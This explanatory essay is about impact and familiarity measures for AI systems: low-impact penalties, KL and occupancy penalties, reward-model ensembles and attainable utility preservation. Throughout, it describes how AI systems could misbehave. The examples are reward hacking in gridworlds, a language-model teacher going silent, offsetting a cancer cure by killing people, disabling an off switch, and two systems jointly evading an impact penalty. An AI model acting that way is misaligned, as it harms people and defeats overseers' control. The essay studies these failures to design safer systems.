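In the world of ten people, suppose the two poor people exchange incomes with two of the others. The average, the poverty rate and the distribution of income stay the same, so the earth mover's distance is zero. But four people's incomes have each changed by 8.

Fields (2019), in *Concepts of social mobility*, distinguishes data that follow the same people over time from anonymous data, which describe a population at each date without tracking individuals. One measure he lists is the average size of the change in each person's income. This is (4 × 8) / 10, or 3.2, for the exchange, eight times its value when the two poor people's incomes rose to 4. Another measure, based on changes in people's ranks, is zero for the rise because nobody overtook anyone.

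Fields and Ok (1996), in *The meaning and measurement of income mobility*, split the total movement of incomes into transfers between people and changes in total income. The rise consists entirely of growth, and the exchange entirely of transfers. The choice of measure also affects comparisons of real countries. Fields cites research in which the United States had more movement between ranks than western Germany, but movement in the United States did less to even out people's longer-term earnings.

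Someone's rank depends on how they compare with other people. *Measuring mobility* (2018) says that mobility would mean nothing to Robinson Crusoe, although changes in his income might matter a great deal. Without information about other people, a single-life check can therefore register a sudden loss of income but not a fall from the top of society to the bottom.

There is a good case for ignoring which person holds which position in the distribution. A historian can judge how a society treats its poor without knowing their names. Over a century, nearly everyone dies and new people take their places, so there is almost nobody to track. Many people also think it makes no moral difference which person is rich and which is poor.

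People form their value judgments in the lives they have led. If an AI system moved every family into another family's home and job overnight, an anonymous measure, which ignores who is in which position, would show no change, while almost everyone would find their life unrecognizable. Such a measure would also miss an exchange of legal rights between two ethnic groups of equal size, because the number of people with each right would stay the same. A designer could detect this exchange by comparing distributions within each group, though someone would have to decide which groups to include.

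People change places in ordinary times too, so a measure that tracks individuals should compare their movement with how much people usually move. It also needs a suitable baseline. A late train can change who gets a job or whom someone marries, and the effects can spread much as they do in SafeLife's grids. Given enough time, almost any action by an AI system might change who holds many of the places, even if the distribution stayed nearly the same. If the measure compared each person's life with the same person's life in the no-action baseline, even trivial actions could get very high scores. An anonymous distance from the no-action baseline would avoid this, and the designer could still compare each person's life with that person's own past.

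## End states and the technologies used to reach them

Rentosertib is an experimental pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. Its developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), used AI to identify a protein that helps cause the scarring and to design a molecule that blocks that protein. Getting from the protein to a molecule worth developing took about 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*.

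The testing has been more conventional. The drug went through a safety trial in 78 healthy volunteers, then a 12-week trial in 71 patients. Average lung capacity rose by 98 milliliters in patients who took 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20 milliliters in those who took a placebo. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first dose in a larger trial, which will compare the drug with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks. Proffitt (2026) calls this trial "surprisingly traditional" in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*.

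A solution to a problem can be new, and so can the method used to find it and the world that results. Rentosertib is a new molecule, and the use of AI to find it was also new, but a world in which fewer people die of one lung disease would be very familiar. Insilico's chief executive told reporters, however, that the protein the drug targets might play a part in more than 60 conditions and looked like a "longevity target". The company says its findings don't establish that rentosertib slows aging. If it did, the same drug, found by the same method, could lead to a world unlike any people have known.

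### Curing cancer with minimum impact

A measure that compares only end states ignores how a solution was found. It also ignores what the solution is, unless that changes a feature on the measure's list. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky explored where this can lead in Arbital's *Low impact*, which imagines asking a very capable AI system to cure cancer while changing as little else as possible. Suppose someone has already found a good way to measure the distance between two outcomes. The system then receives a penalty in proportion to

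E[ ‖(*o* | *π*₀) − (*o* | *π*)‖ ],

where (*o* | *π*) is the outcome of the system's plan, (*o* | *π*₀) is the outcome if it does nothing, and E stands for the average over everything the system thinks might happen.

Curing cancer reduces the number of people who die each year, so the system can lower its penalty by also killing as many people as the cure saves. Yudkowsky calls this an offsetting action. A measure of distance from past experience has the same flaw if it includes death rates, because it would rate the world with the killings as more familiar than the world with only the cure.

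Some offsetting actions are desirable. Naiff and Goel point out that a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries should close it again. They think undoing old changes is more dangerous, since people may have made decisions that depend on those changes.

The system could also try to stop the world from changing. It might alter its programmers' brains so that they do whatever they would have done without it, or spread across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies as it would have been.

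Chaotic systems cause a different problem, because small disturbances in the weather grow until they move almost every molecule in the atmosphere. A sneeze today may therefore leave next year's air as far from the baseline as a deliberate hurricane would. The penalty then no longer affects the system's choices, as happened in one version of the sushi experiment. Counting how many things an action affects doesn't help, because every action affects everything a little. Yudkowsky (2015) notes in *Safe impact measure* that a one-gram weight on Earth accelerates the Moon by about 4 × 10⁻³¹ meters per second squared. A system that didn't know about such tiny effects might behave cautiously in training, then lose its caution once it was capable enough to notice them.

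One response is to count only effects that the system can predict. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, imagine an AI system that serves a fickle voter apricots instead of biscuits on the morning of a very close election. The breakfast decides the result, but they would still call its impact low because many other small events could have done the same. Yudkowsky worries that such a rule might let a system release poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. A measure that ignores victims' identities would avoid this, because the system could still predict the number of deaths.

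### Ordinary paint and self-replicating paint

Offsetting happens because the formula penalizes the welcome consequences of a cure along with everything else. A designer could try exempting whatever follows from completing the task. Yudkowsky tests this idea on a system told to paint all cars pink. If it uses ordinary paint, people will notice and wonder what happened to their cars, and we wouldn't want the system to blur their vision to prevent this. But it could also use paint made of tiny machines that keep copying themselves after the cars are pink and eventually consume bystanders. The exemption would cover these deaths as well as people's puzzlement, because both follow from painting the cars.

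People accept one of these consequences and not the other, but a measure that relies on this difference must include information about what people value. The hope was that "change little" would be much simpler to specify than "do nothing bad". Yudkowsky considers avoiding this dependence on values by exempting only consequences that most ways of doing the task would have. Most ways of painting a car pink lead its owner to notice, and very few lead to runaway machines. But we would want a system shutting down a nuclear power plant to prevent radioactive leaks even if leaks were typical of shutdowns. A rule that penalized only larger effects than usual would permit this extra care, but someone would still have to decide which ways of doing a task to use in determining what is usual.

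In *Safe impact measure*, Yudkowsky gives a reason to keep looking for a measure that doesn't depend on human values. A limit on changes to everything would also limit changes to the things people care about. He finds it easy to imagine aliens with very different minds inventing a measure that we would also consider safe.

Naiff and Goel describe an AI system that realizes its work has pushed the Earth very slightly to one side, which will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Measured by the mass moved, killing every human would be a trivial change by comparison. A limit loose enough to permit the shift in orbits would therefore also permit the killings.

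If values can't be avoided, a measure could still help people apply their own values. Yudkowsky suggests using the measure to rank a plan's effects from largest to smallest, then asking human operators which to allow. For a cancer cure, they might approve people feeling healthier and the population growing, and tell the system to minimize all other effects. Designers would have to keep the system from learning to seek out harmful effects that operators would approve by mistake.

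### Permitting one intended effect

Armstrong and Levinstein accept that nobody can list every harm in advance, but they think people can usually describe the one result they want. Their system maximizes

*U* = *u* − *μR*,

where *u* is its score for the task, *R* measures its impact and *μ* sets the weight of the penalty. They cap *u* so that no amount of success can justify an enormous impact. The impact is the distance from the no-action baseline, using billions of variables like those in Armstrong's 2017 proposal.

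The simplest way to get useful work from the system would be to start with a *μ* so high that it does nothing, then lower it gradually. Armstrong and Levinstein think this is unsafe because the system might do nothing through a million adjustments and become dangerous at the next one. There may be no safe setting, because even a small achievement could attract attention and affect economic policy or the future of AI.

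Instead, they suggest exempting a single effect. In one version, the system can send a message, and *R* compares its world with one in which a random generator produced the same message. This discourages the system from influencing the world in any other way. But the message is exempt, so it could contain instructions for building self-replicating machines.

Another version uses an announcement of success. Suppose investors will buy one of 1,000 stocks. The AI system chooses the stock if it is on, and a random process chooses it if the system is off. The investors will later announce whether their stock beat all the others, and *R* compares only worlds in which they announce that it did. The system can choose the winning stock, but it must otherwise keep the world close to one in which the investors were lucky.

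The same method might solve the problem of the cancer cure. Suppose a laboratory will test one of 1,000 molecules, only one of which works. In the world where the laboratory picks it by luck, patients recover and death rates fall, so the system has no reason to hide or offset the cure. Self-replicating machines don't appear in that world, so releasing them would still count as an impact. The method thus separates the effects of the cure from those of the machines without relying on human preferences. Its weakness is that success without the system must be reasonably likely. If only an extraordinary accident could produce the cure, the world with that accident may be strange in other ways, and staying close to it may not be safe.

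The last proposal uses two AI systems to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Each system calculates one of the two coordinates and considers only the case where the other is off. In that case the laser would miss anyway, so giving the right coordinate has little impact. Both systems are in fact on, so the laser hits the asteroid. The plan works only if neither system can find out that the other is on.

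A similar arrangement could defeat an impact penalty. In an example Arbital credits to Armstrong, two systems have the same task, and each is ready to take over if the other stops. Each would calculate that its own actions made almost no difference, even if together they transformed the world.

### Whether the means should count

There is a good case for judging only the end state, since that is what people have to live in. A patient whose lungs recover has little reason to care whether a chemist or a computer program found the drug. Every method was also new once. When surgeons began using ether in 1846, they were used to operating on patients who were awake, so a rule that favored familiar methods would have favored surgery without anesthesia, despite the pain it caused.

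The technology used to reach an end state can have side effects that a short list of features doesn't capture. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports rare cases of liver toxicity, diarrhea and low potassium in the 12-week trial of rentosertib. Such effects would hardly change a country's life expectancy.

New technologies can also fail in ways nobody has thought of. Doctors know what to watch for with a drug that millions of people have taken. With a new drug, they limit the harm by starting with small groups and stopping if something goes wrong. They couldn't do this with a cure that copied itself from person to person, because they couldn't keep it within the test group. Yudkowsky proposes that an AI system should make plans that people can abort, so any self-replicating machines it built would have a way to destroy themselves and all their copies.

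Some capabilities also remain after a technology has achieved its purpose. Machines that can find and destroy every tumor in the world could presumably destroy healthy tissue too. Those machines and the AI system that built them would still exist after the last tumor was gone.

A defender of end states can reply that a complete description of the end state already includes all this. The machines are still in people's bodies, the AI system is still running, and people remember what happened. On this view, someone who objects to the means is objecting to a description that leaves out some features of the end state.

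A penalty applied at every step may still depend only on the end state, not on how the system reached it. Naiff and Goel discuss a penalty on each step's change in distance from the baseline. If the distance rises from 0 to 5 and then falls to 1, the penalties are 5 and −4. Without discounting for later steps, they add up to 1, the final distance. To penalize the detour, a designer could count only increases in distance or use the greatest distance reached.

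The reply works well for capacities that last, though a designer would have to find a way to measure them. It works less well for harms that leave no trace. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that a 19th-century Londoner who left no record probably had very little impact on the world. But if someone had murdered that Londoner and left no evidence, most people would think the murder mattered, whatever the world looks like now. A complete description is also impractical for measuring familiarity, because with enough features every world is new. A designer may do better with a short list of features for the end state and separate checks on the means.

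### Familiar actions and familiar states

Machine-learning researchers face a similar choice when they train an AI system on an imperfect proxy for what they want. They often have a trusted policy, a way of choosing actions that they consider reasonably safe, such as imitating people. They can require the system to take actions similar to that policy's or to reach states similar to those the policy would reach. These requirements differ because familiar actions can lead to unfamiliar states. Burning coal and driving cars, for example, are leading to climates that Frame and colleagues classify as unfamiliar or unknown. An unfamiliar action, such as giving a patient a new drug, can also return the patient's lungs to a familiar state.

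A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, stays close to familiar actions. Suppose a person is equally likely to follow any of 10,000 plans. An ordinary optimizer picks the plan with the highest score, which may score well only because of an error in the proxy. A quantilizer set to 1% picks at random from the best 100, so no plan becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was for the person. If people following their usual plans would cause a disaster once in a million times, the quantilizer would cause one at most once in 10,000. The designer doesn't need to know which plans are dangerous, only that people rarely choose them.

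A more common method is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the system's policy *π* and the trusted policy *β*:

KL(*π* ‖ *β*) = Σ *π*(*a*) log(*π*(*a*) / *β*(*a*)),

where the sum covers every possible action *a*. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A quantilizer set to 1% has a divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats. The divergence is infinite if the system ever takes an action that the trusted policy never takes, which makes the penalty look very safe. Developers have used it to keep chatbots close to an earlier version of the model while training them on human feedback.

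*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes a weakness in this method. Designers usually don't have the trusted policy itself, only a model that predicts what trusted people would do. In a new situation, a sensible model's predictions are uncertain, so it gives some probability to actions that those people would never take. The system can then take these actions with a modest penalty.

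Suppose the model has learned from people who have never been through a blackout. One hypothesis is that they would behave normally in one. Another is that they would stop what they were doing and do whatever earns the most reward. Both fit the data equally well, and the second is less probable only because it takes longer to describe. In the idealized predictor that Cohen and colleagues study, each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's probability. If the second needs 20 extra bits, it gets about a millionth of the first's weight. A system could then pursue reward from the start of the blackout with a total divergence of about 20 bits, or 14 nats, however long it continued.

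More training data barely helps. Cohen and colleagues prove that simple events that have never happened before keep occurring, and each one gives the system another opportunity to avoid the penalty on unfamiliar actions. That penalty is therefore least reliable in unfamiliar situations.

One experiment tested part of this argument by training a language model to play a teacher talking with a student. The reward was higher when the student's replies sounded more positive, and an empty reply counted as neutral. With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing. The first few silences used much of this budget, because after those the original model was also likely to stay silent. With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher went silent only some of the time. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the original model's teaching above the 20-nat teacher's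 89% of the time. The experiment showed that a system can switch to a simple, inhuman behavior and continue it using little more of its budget. It didn't test whether the behaviors that earn the most reward are usually simple, and a silent teacher is far from a catastrophe.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose considering several plausible models of the trusted people and giving each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three models give an action probabilities of 30%, 20% and zero, it gets zero. The remaining probability goes to asking a human for help. If one of the models is correct, a policy within a given divergence of this cautious imitator is also within that divergence of the trusted people. However, nobody yet knows a practical way to compute this imitator, and staying this close to human behavior could hold back a system that might do better. *Check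 Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) found that a simpler form of caution, selectively quitting a task, made language-model agents safer.

### Comparing the two penalties

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compared penalties on unfamiliar actions with penalties on unfamiliar states. For states, it used the occupancy measure, which records how much time a policy spends in each state, giving less weight to later times. Because this measure covers the whole path, a harmful intermediate stage can add to the penalty even if the end state looks normal.

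Small differences in action can add up to a large difference in state. In one task, a system gives insulin to simulated patients with diabetes, and its proxy reward puts too much weight on saving money. At any moment, its doses are only slightly smaller than the trusted policy's, but over time the patients' blood sugar moves far outside the healthy range. This change has little effect on a penalty based on actions but does increase one based on states.

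In the traffic task, the proxy was average speed, which self-driving cars raised by blocking the ramps onto a highway so that cars already on the highway could move freely. In the pandemic task, the proxy left out the political cost of some lockdown decisions. The tomato task was a gridworld in which a robot could stand in a sprinkler that made every plant look watered. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better. Each figure for a penalty is the best median result the researchers found across all the weights and both formulas they tried.

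| Task | Trusted policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on states | Penalty on states and actions together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.34 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −11.17 |
| Blood sugar (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −54.7 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.07 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, the systems did much worse than the trusted policy. Penalizing unfamiliar states worked better than penalizing unfamiliar actions in every task except traffic, where the result for states also varied a great deal between runs. Penalizing both together worked best in three of the four tasks. The researchers chose the best weights using the true reward, which a designer wouldn't normally know, but penalties on states worked over a wider range of weights than penalties on actions.

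Laidlaw and colleagues also proved a guarantee for the combined penalty. If *g* is the improvement in the proxy over the trusted policy, the improvement in the true reward is at least

(1/*r*) · (*g* − √((1 − *r*²) · *χ*²)),

with both improvements in standard deviations. Here *r* is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the trusted policy. The distance *χ*² (chi-squared) is 1 if the system visits the situations it encounters twice as often, on average, as the trusted policy does, and 4 if it visits them five times as often. Suppose *r* is 0.8 and the proxy improves by 1. If *χ*² is 1, the true reward improves by at least 0.5. If *χ*² is 4, the guarantee allows it to fall by 0.25. Almost no penalty on actions alone can provide such a guarantee.

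Staying close to a trusted policy can also block improvements. In the pandemic task, a system trained directly on the true reward scored −2.65, far better than any of the penalized systems. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a system designed to avoid this problem. Before learning from a new experience, the system predicts how it would behave if it learned from the experience and if it didn't, and scores both futures by its current estimate of what is valuable. It rejects the experience if learning from it would lower the score. In four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, the system did about as well as one trained on the true reward, but it first needed examples without cheating.

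For a chatbot that answers a single message, the penalties on actions and states are the same, because the user alone determines the state it acts in. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two to differ once developers trained language models on longer conversations and tasks. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) found that models trained on whole conversations still exploited the reward, even though longer conversations might have made cheating easier to spot by keeping repeated tricks visible in the transcript. Some of their tricks, such as asking several questions at once, were the same as those of models trained on single replies.

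Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models text versions of simple gridworlds, each with a visible reward and a hidden score that measured what the designers wanted. In a version of the tomato task, GPT-5-mini earned a visible reward of 13.3 but a hidden score of 3.4. Training smaller models directly on the visible reward widened the gap.

Another task tested whether a model would let itself be switched off. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a very high hidden score, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the square that switched it off for an object to collect. It walked onto the square and concluded that it had picked up the object. A measure based only on the result would rate this as safe, although the model might behave differently once it understood what the square did.

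## Measuring by human values instead of by features

A feature-based measure requires someone to choose the features and their weights. A designer could instead use value models, which predict how people would judge a world state. The designer fits several models to the same evidence about people's values, uses each one to rate a new world state, and takes the spread of the ratings as the distance, so the more the ratings differ, the less familiar the state is.

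The idea comes from Steiner's series of posts, which ends with *Goodhart: Endgame*. He treats familiar conditions as the worlds where many different models of a person's preferences roughly agree. He can't define them as the worlds where a model matches the person's true values, because he denies that people have a single set of true values.

This approach avoids the problem with the two weather vocabularies. A value model rates worlds rather than descriptions of them, so translating "rainy" into "Minnesotan" changes neither the ratings nor their spread. The choice of description can still affect what a model learns.

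### Two models and a contented society

Suppose people have lived in three kinds of society and rated each from 0 to 10. The societies with more pleasure have always had more achievement too, and people have rated them higher. Model A measures a society's value by its pleasure, and model B measures it by its achievement.

| Society | Pleasure | Achievement | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
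| Known, poor | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Known, middling | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Known, good | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| New, a drug keeps everyone happy and idle | 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| New, more of both | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Both models fit the known cases perfectly, but they disagree completely about the society on the drug. They agree about the last society, although both of its features lie outside their known ranges. A check for range novelty would therefore flag the last society, while a measure of disagreement would permit it.

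With *k* models, a designer could use the standard deviation of their ratings,

*d*(*w*) = √( Σ (*V*ᵢ(*w*) − *V̄*(*w*))² / *k* ),

where *V*ᵢ(*w*) is model *i*'s rating of world *w* and *V̄*(*w*) is the average rating.

The result depends heavily on which models the designer includes. Any model of the form *q* × pleasure + (1 − *q*) × achievement fits the known cases, and it rates the society on the drug at 1 + 8*q*. If every included model has a *q* between 0.4 and 0.6, the ratings run only from 4.2 to 5.8, and the society looks fairly familiar. A model with a *q* of 2 also fits the known cases, but it rates the society at 17. Someone has to decide whether that model is reasonable. Steiner accepts this, and thinks people may want an AI system to model them in a particular way without having a deep justification for it.

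A designer who worries that the models are too similar could search for the one that differs most. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) describes a test of this kind for a model already in use. The test trains a second model to disagree with the first on new data while still agreeing with it on the old data. It raises an alarm if the second model disagrees with the first much more often than it could on familiar data. In the example, such a search would start from model A and find model B.

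An AI system also needs a rule for acting on the spread. Steiner imagines ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine rate a meal at 2 out of 10, and the last rates it at 1,000. The average is 101.8, so a system that went by averages would serve this meal over one that all ten models rated at 9. Steiner would give more weight to the pessimistic ratings or subtract a penalty for the spread. He adds that this caution makes no sense if one of the models is correct and we just don't know which. In that case, we should average the ratings, weighting each by the probability that its model is correct.

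### Ensembles of reward models

Steiner calls his collection of models largely a theoretical convenience, but machine-learning researchers have built similar collections. Developers who train chatbots on human feedback train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, so that it gives higher scores to the responses people prefer. They then train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Researchers call a group of reward models an ensemble. Unlike Steiner, researchers who use ensembles generally assume that there is a correct score, and they treat disagreement between the models as a sign that the models' scores are unreliable.

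In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a large reward model in place of people so they could check the results against a known standard. They trained ensembles of five smaller models on its judgments, using the same data but different random starting points. They then compared three ways of combining the five scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for variance.

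In one test, a language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each request and the ensemble picked the best. As scored by the large model, the picks were up to about 30% better than those of a single reward model. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the training judgments to imitate disagreement among people, the gain rose to about 75%. With this noise, picking by the average eventually made the answers worse, but picking by either of the two cautious rules did not.

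When the researchers trained the language model on the ensemble's scores, they needed both the cautious rules and a small penalty on divergence from the original language model, with a weight of 0.01. Without an ensemble, the weight had to be 20 times as large, and the answers were noticeably worse.

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues used real human judgments and reached a less hopeful conclusion. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models from five base models that differed only in their random settings and the text they saw. On familiar data, the 25 were almost equally accurate. The largest models predicted people's choices between summaries 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

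When two reward models built from different base models each ranked 16 outputs from a language model, they disagreed on which was best more than half the time, both for summaries and for a chatbot's replies. Training a language model on one reward model's scores increased the disagreement. Steiner's approach needs models like these, which agree on known cases but differ on new ones.

Ensembles of five reward models trained from different base models also selected better summaries. A larger reward model rated their selections above the original language model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that shared a base model and 85.3% for single reward models.

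### Errors that every model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues also found changes that no ensemble prevented. In the chatbot's training data, about 8% of replies contained lists, among both the replies people preferred and those they rejected. After training on the ensemble's scores, about half of the chatbot's replies contained lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied twice as much from the original text. When the reward was for factual accuracy instead, summaries became short and left out numbers. Every model in the ensemble rewarded these changes, so a penalty for disagreement between models could do little to stop them.

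Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that this happens because ensembles tend to show uncertainty near the line between good and bad outputs but too little far from the training data. Training can then push a language model into a region where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. This is a serious flaw in a measure of familiarity, because its main purpose is to detect worlds far from anything people know.

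Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that disagreement can't detect shared errors. Suppose there are *J* models, each with errors of variance *σ*², and the average correlation between two models' errors is *ρ*. Then

variance of the average's error = *σ*² (1/*J* + *ρ*(*J* − 1)/*J*),

expected disagreement = *σ*² (1 − *ρ*)(*J* − 1)/*J*,

where disagreement is the variance of the models' scores around their average. With five models and a *σ* of 1, we get the following.

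| Correlation between errors | Disagreement | Variance of the average's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

Each row adds up to 1. If the individual models are equally inaccurate in all three cases, the ensemble that looks most certain has the least reliable average.

We can't tell from the scores alone which row we are in. If five models all rate a world at 7, its true value may be 7, or it may be 3 with every model scoring it 4 too high. Afrin and Shihab conclude that only outside evidence or further assumptions can settle this. A single outside judge isn't enough, because an error by the judge looks the same as an error that all the models share. Two judges with unrelated errors, such as a program that checks answers exactly and a separate language model, would solve the problem. But we have no exact check for world states, and people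 can't yet report what it is like to live in a world that has never existed.

Searching makes shared errors more dangerous. Afrin and Shihab show that, under certain assumptions, when a system picks the option with the highest average score out of *K*, the score can overstate that option's quality, on average, by at most an amount proportional to √(log *K*). Going from 100 options to 10,000 raises that limit by about 41%. An AI system that searches a huge number of possible worlds is therefore likely to find some that every model overrates.

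Using more varied models doesn't reliably solve this. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on grade-school math problems, using the average verdict of four models from different developers as the reward. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising. The experiment used only the average, so it doesn't show whether a penalty for disagreement would have helped.

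Limited compute pushes developers toward less varied ensembles. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes an ensemble of ten small scoring units attached to the same frozen language model, with only 20,480 adjustable numbers in total. This takes little compute, but all ten scores depend on one model's representation of the text. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared several ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty and found that the underlying model's size and how it had been trained beforehand mattered most.

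Conservative training does not always make up for a weak ensemble either. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that language models trained to stay closer to a trusted model exploited errors in the reward more when training later continued on new outputs. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) advises against treating disagreement as a complete test for abnormal inputs. Eisenstein and colleagues recommend methods that explicitly track how far an output lies from the training data. For world states, that would mean measuring distance between features again, which value models were supposed to replace.

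### Change in what agents can achieve

Alex Turner, who led the SafeLife study of penalties based on other goals, brings in values differently. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, he asks why some events strike us as a big deal. Losing your sight or being locked in a room matters enormously to you, though it changes very little of the physical world. Rearranging stars that nobody can ever reach would change vastly more of it and matter to no one. Turner concludes that impact is a change in agents' attainable utility, his term for how well they can get what they want.

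Turner also argues that impact doesn't depend on what we think the world is made of. A $20,000 bonus feels just as important to someone who has learned particle physics as to someone who hasn't. If he is right, a long list of physical variables is a poor starting point for measuring how much an AI system has affected people.

The SafeLife penalty is a version of his method, attainable utility preservation, which doesn't try to calculate what people can achieve. It considers only the AI system's own ability to achieve a set of extra goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, subtract from the reward for each action

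*λ* · Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)| / Σ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅).

Here *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is how well the system could achieve goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that goal as well as possible. ∅ stands for doing nothing, and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose there are two extra goals, and the system could score 10 on each after doing nothing. Breaking a machine would reduce these scores to 4 and 7. The changes add up to 9, and dividing by 20, the sum of the two scores after doing nothing, gives 0.45. With a *λ* of 0.67, the system loses about 0.3 points of reward for breaking the machine.

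The formula penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. If it penalized only losses, a system facing shutdown could disable its off switch without penalty, because staying on would increase its ability to achieve almost every goal.

The researchers tested the method in five gridworlds, with 30 random goals and no information about which side effects mattered.

| Side effect to avoid | Attainable utility | Relative reachability | No penalty |
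|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | avoided | avoided | caused |
| Bumping into a person | avoided | avoided | caused |
| Disabling the off switch | avoided | caused | caused |
| Putting a rescued vase back in danger | avoided | caused | avoided |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | avoided | avoided | avoided |

Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which penalizes a system for making states harder to reach. Attainable utility preservation worked with just five random goals, which suggests that the ability to achieve one goal often rises and falls with the ability to achieve others. A version of this method that learned by trial and error instead of planning ahead disabled the off switch because it missed the delayed effect.

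Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the stepwise inaction baseline and penalized gains. The results are therefore better evidence for those two choices than for replacing states with goals. In SafeLife, the system derived its extra goal from its own random exploration. When Turner and colleagues set the penalty's weight too high, the agent stopped moving.

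Krakovna objected that randomly chosen goals in the real world would mostly concern things like the positions of air molecules, so the penalty would have little to do with anything people value. Choosing better goals requires some knowledge of human values. One reader of Turner's post argued that the method therefore depends on progress in teaching values to AI systems. Another replied that a small error in the extra goals should do much less harm than a small error in the goal the system maximizes.

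Another objection is that preserving people's beliefs about what they can achieve can mean keeping them from noticing danger. If someone driving toward a cliff were about to realize it, the realization would sharply lower their estimate of their prospects, so an AI system trying to preserve that estimate would have a reason to distract them. Turner agreed that the formal definitions weren't yet good enough to serve as an AI system's explicit objective. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) addresses a more practical weakness, the lack of a principled way to set *λ*. Its method raises *λ* after each observed harm and lowers it after safe actions.

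Attainable utility doesn't measure familiarity. If thieves empty your bank account, you can achieve much less than before, but theft is familiar. Suppose instead that each person's memories moved overnight into another body of similar age and health. People could pursue many of their goals about as well as before, yet they would have no settled answers to questions about marriage, inheritance or guilt. Like other penalties measured against a no-action baseline, this one is also zero for a system that does nothing while the world becomes unrecognizable.

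### Whether people judge strange cases badly

Value models learn from people's judgments, so it matters whether those judgments become less reliable in strange cases. In *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017), Edouard Machery argues that this happens with the cases philosophers invent to test their theories. Many of these cases are unusual, and many separate features that normally occur together, which makes them examples of combination novelty. People learn to apply a concept when its usual signs appear together, and they get little practice at deciding which sign matters when they don't. Machery concludes that philosophers should stop relying on judgments about most such cases.

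His evidence is that these judgments vary with things that should make no difference, such as the order of the cases or the reader's background. In one case, a man's brain has changed, unknown to him, so that his beliefs about the temperature are always correct. People who are reliably right normally have some reason to think they are right, but he has none. In 2008 Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg reported that people were more likely to say he knows the temperature after reading about a lucky guess than after reading about a clear case of knowledge.

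Jennifer Wright published a similar experiment in 2010 that also tested clear cases. The order of the cases changed people's answers about the strange cases but not the clear ones, and people were less confident about the strange cases. This is encouraging for a measure of familiarity, since designers could treat low confidence as a warning sign. Training may not reduce the effect of order much, since Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that order affected professional philosophers' judgments about moral dilemmas at least as much as other people's.

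Timothy Williamson, a leading critic of this kind of skepticism, replies that we judge imaginary cases with the same abilities we use every day, so doubts about those judgments extend to everyday ones. Machery thinks ordinary cases mostly lack the features that cause the trouble. Other critics question the size of the effects. Joanna Demaree-Cotton estimated in a 2016 review of experiments on moral judgment that about 80% of judgments would stay the same under a different order or wording.

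Some strange cases also produce wide agreement. An early study suggested that East Asian and Western students disagreed about whether a well-founded belief that is true only by luck counts as knowledge. Later studies, including one Machery co-wrote, found that people in several cultures mostly say it doesn't. In a survey of 70,000 people in 42 countries, published in 2020, 81% approved of diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Only 51% approved of pushing a man in front of it to save the five. Hardly anyone has been in either situation, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain the difference.

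These results give some support to measuring disagreement directly instead of inferring it from strangeness. But they come from people reading a paragraph about an imaginary case. People who lived in a strange world would have years to learn about it. That might make their judgments clearer, or it might change their values so much that the models no longer fit.

### Familiar disputes and unanimous verdicts

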